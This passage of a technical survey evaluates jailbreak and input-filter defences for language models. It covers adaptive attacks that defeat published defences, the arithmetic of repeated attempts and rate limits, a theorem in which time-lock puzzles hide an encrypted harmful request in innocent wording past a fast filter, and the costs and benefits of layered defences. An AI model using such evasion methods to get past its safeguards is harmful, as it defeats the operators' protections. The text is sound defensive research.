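Defences for language models also need to be tested against attackers who adapt to them. Lifting a few artificial restrictions on the attacker was enough to defeat Robust Encodings, and back-translation lost most of its benefit once attackers could query the whole system. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences for chat models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Two defences that add markers or reminders to the prompt let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but an adaptive search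 succeeded over 95% of the time.

Those twelve defences include special training and detectors as well as changes to the prompt, so the results do not directly measure the text cleaners in earlier sections. They do show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence is secure. Human attackers did better than the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios. The participants in a public competition together succeeded in all of them.

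Keeping the preprocessing step T secret helps only a little. One of the twelve defences runs the model a second time with a hidden task and compares its actions in the two runs. The attacker's search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% with full knowledge. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that attackers can often guess the preprocessing because there are few common choices. It proposes encrypting each file with a secret key before the detector reads it. Encryption would not suit an ordinary language model, which has learnt to read plain text.

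### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also simply try again. If each attempt independently passes with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance | Chance within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 11 | 89% |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 40% |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 10% |
| 0.25% | 277 | 920 | 2% |

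A defence that stops 95% of attempts gives an attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tries. The operator has to run the defence on every input. If the defence runs the model on ten copies of each prompt and one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the system handles about 45,000 prompts and makes about 405,000 extra model calls for every 45 attacks.

Real attempts are seldom independent. If T and f are deterministic, sending the same blocked text 45 times fails every time. Success rates can also differ widely between targets even when the average is 5%. If half of the attacker's goals have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half are impossible, at least one of 45 attempts succeeds about 50% of the time instead of 90%.

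Repeated attacks can succeed on many of the same inputs, so extra attempts add less than they would if they were independent. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked an image defence that combines several classifiers, one run left it with 10% accuracy. Three runs would have left 0.1% if they had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every image, but they left 7%. Switching to a different kind of attack and repeating it reduced accuracy to zero. In text, at least one of 34 strings got past Khan and P's informed sanitiser 54% of the time, whereas independence would predict 99%.

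Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt, and in that case the formula understates the risk.

Limiting queries per account takes little computation and lowers an attacker's chance of success. An attacker with a 5% chance per attempt succeeds 40% of the time in ten attempts. A limit of ten also blocks most automated searches, which need many more queries. But using five accounts raises the attacker's chance to 92%, and an attacker with a copy of the system can practise offline and submit only the input that worked.

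An operator who mainly fears query attacks can alter the model's reported scores instead of its input. *Dashed Line Defense* compares this approach with random preprocessing. Both mislead an attacker who relies on scores, but altering only the scores leaves the model's answer unchanged.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no fast prompt filter can work. The main theorem makes these assumptions:

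- The filter runs much faster than the model it protects and can't use the model's weights once deployed.
- It has to accept nearly all innocent prompts, and these are highly varied.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors.

The solution to a standard time-lock puzzle is the remainder left after squaring a number many times and dividing by n. For example, squaring 2 ten times and dividing by 77 leaves 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, but someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. Real puzzles use an n so large that nobody knows how to factor it quickly.

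The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request:

1. The attacker encrypts the request with a key that comes from the puzzle's solution.
2. A language model writes an innocent-looking prompt. The puzzle and the encrypted request take the place of the random numbers that normally decide its choice of words.
3. The target model recovers those numbers from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

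The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. A related theorem covers preprocessing defences, which edit prompts instead of rejecting them. It shows that if a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in text, can survive every edit the filter may make, the harmful request can survive too. How much rewriting the theorem covers depends on how robust watermarks can be made, and Ball and colleagues say that fully provable watermarking is not yet achievable.

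The main theorem applies when the filter takes far less computation than the model (c_T ≪ c_f), which is what makes a filter attractive. It would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but such a filter would roughly double the computation, and someone would have to ensure that it was safe.

The theorem proves only that vulnerable models exist. Ball and colleagues concede that theirs behaves in a contrived way, since it looks for puzzles in the wording of its prompts and solves them. They answer that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial before criminals exploited them, and cite the theft of over $60 million in an attack on Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a fair reason for caution, but the theorem provides no estimate of how many ordinary jailbreaks a filter will miss. A scanner that doesn't decode Base64 is at a similar disadvantage against a model that can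 read it, but its operator can add a decoder.

### What an imperfect defence is worth

Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues likewise don't count a defence as secure if an attacker can defeat it with a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors. These are sensible standards for deciding whether a defence can be broken, but an operator also cares how often attackers will make the effort.

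An attack is profitable on average if pv > a, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, v is the value of a success and a is the cost of an attempt. Lowering p from 50% to 5% raises the break-even value of v from 2a to 20a. This would deter many spammers, but not someone trying to steal a large payment. The benefit shrinks if attackers share what they find, because thousands can copy an attack that one person found.

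Many real attackers probably don't adapt to the defence, but there is little direct evidence of how many. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors can block some "unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks", which is a reasonable judgement rather than a measurement. The attackers in the 2018 phishing campaign did adapt, choosing invisible characters to get past a filter, but a simple Unicode rule would have removed those characters.

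The usual response to an imperfect defence is to combine it with others. *Shield* (2018), which compresses images before classification, states that its defence is not expected to be used on its own. If two layers each miss 5% of attacks, only 0.25% get through both when their misses are independent, but 5% get through when both miss the same attacks.

Khan and P's results are close to the better case, in which the two defences work independently. Using their informed sanitiser and retraining together cut the average success rate of fixed attack strings to 2.8%, compared with the 3.0% expected if the two were independent.

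Layering defences has hindered adaptive attackers much less. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained image classifier made it no more robust than adversarial training alone. An attack on three image classifiers that voted on each answer reduced their combined accuracy to 1.5%. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of several detectors. The best defences to layer are therefore those that fail for different reasons, such as a Unicode rule and a retrained model, and the only convincing test is an attack on all the layers together. Each layer also adds delay and false alarms. Two filters that each reject 5% of ordinary prompts will together reject 9.75% if their mistakes are independent. Layers whose failures don't overlap therefore catch more attacks but also reject more legitimate prompts.
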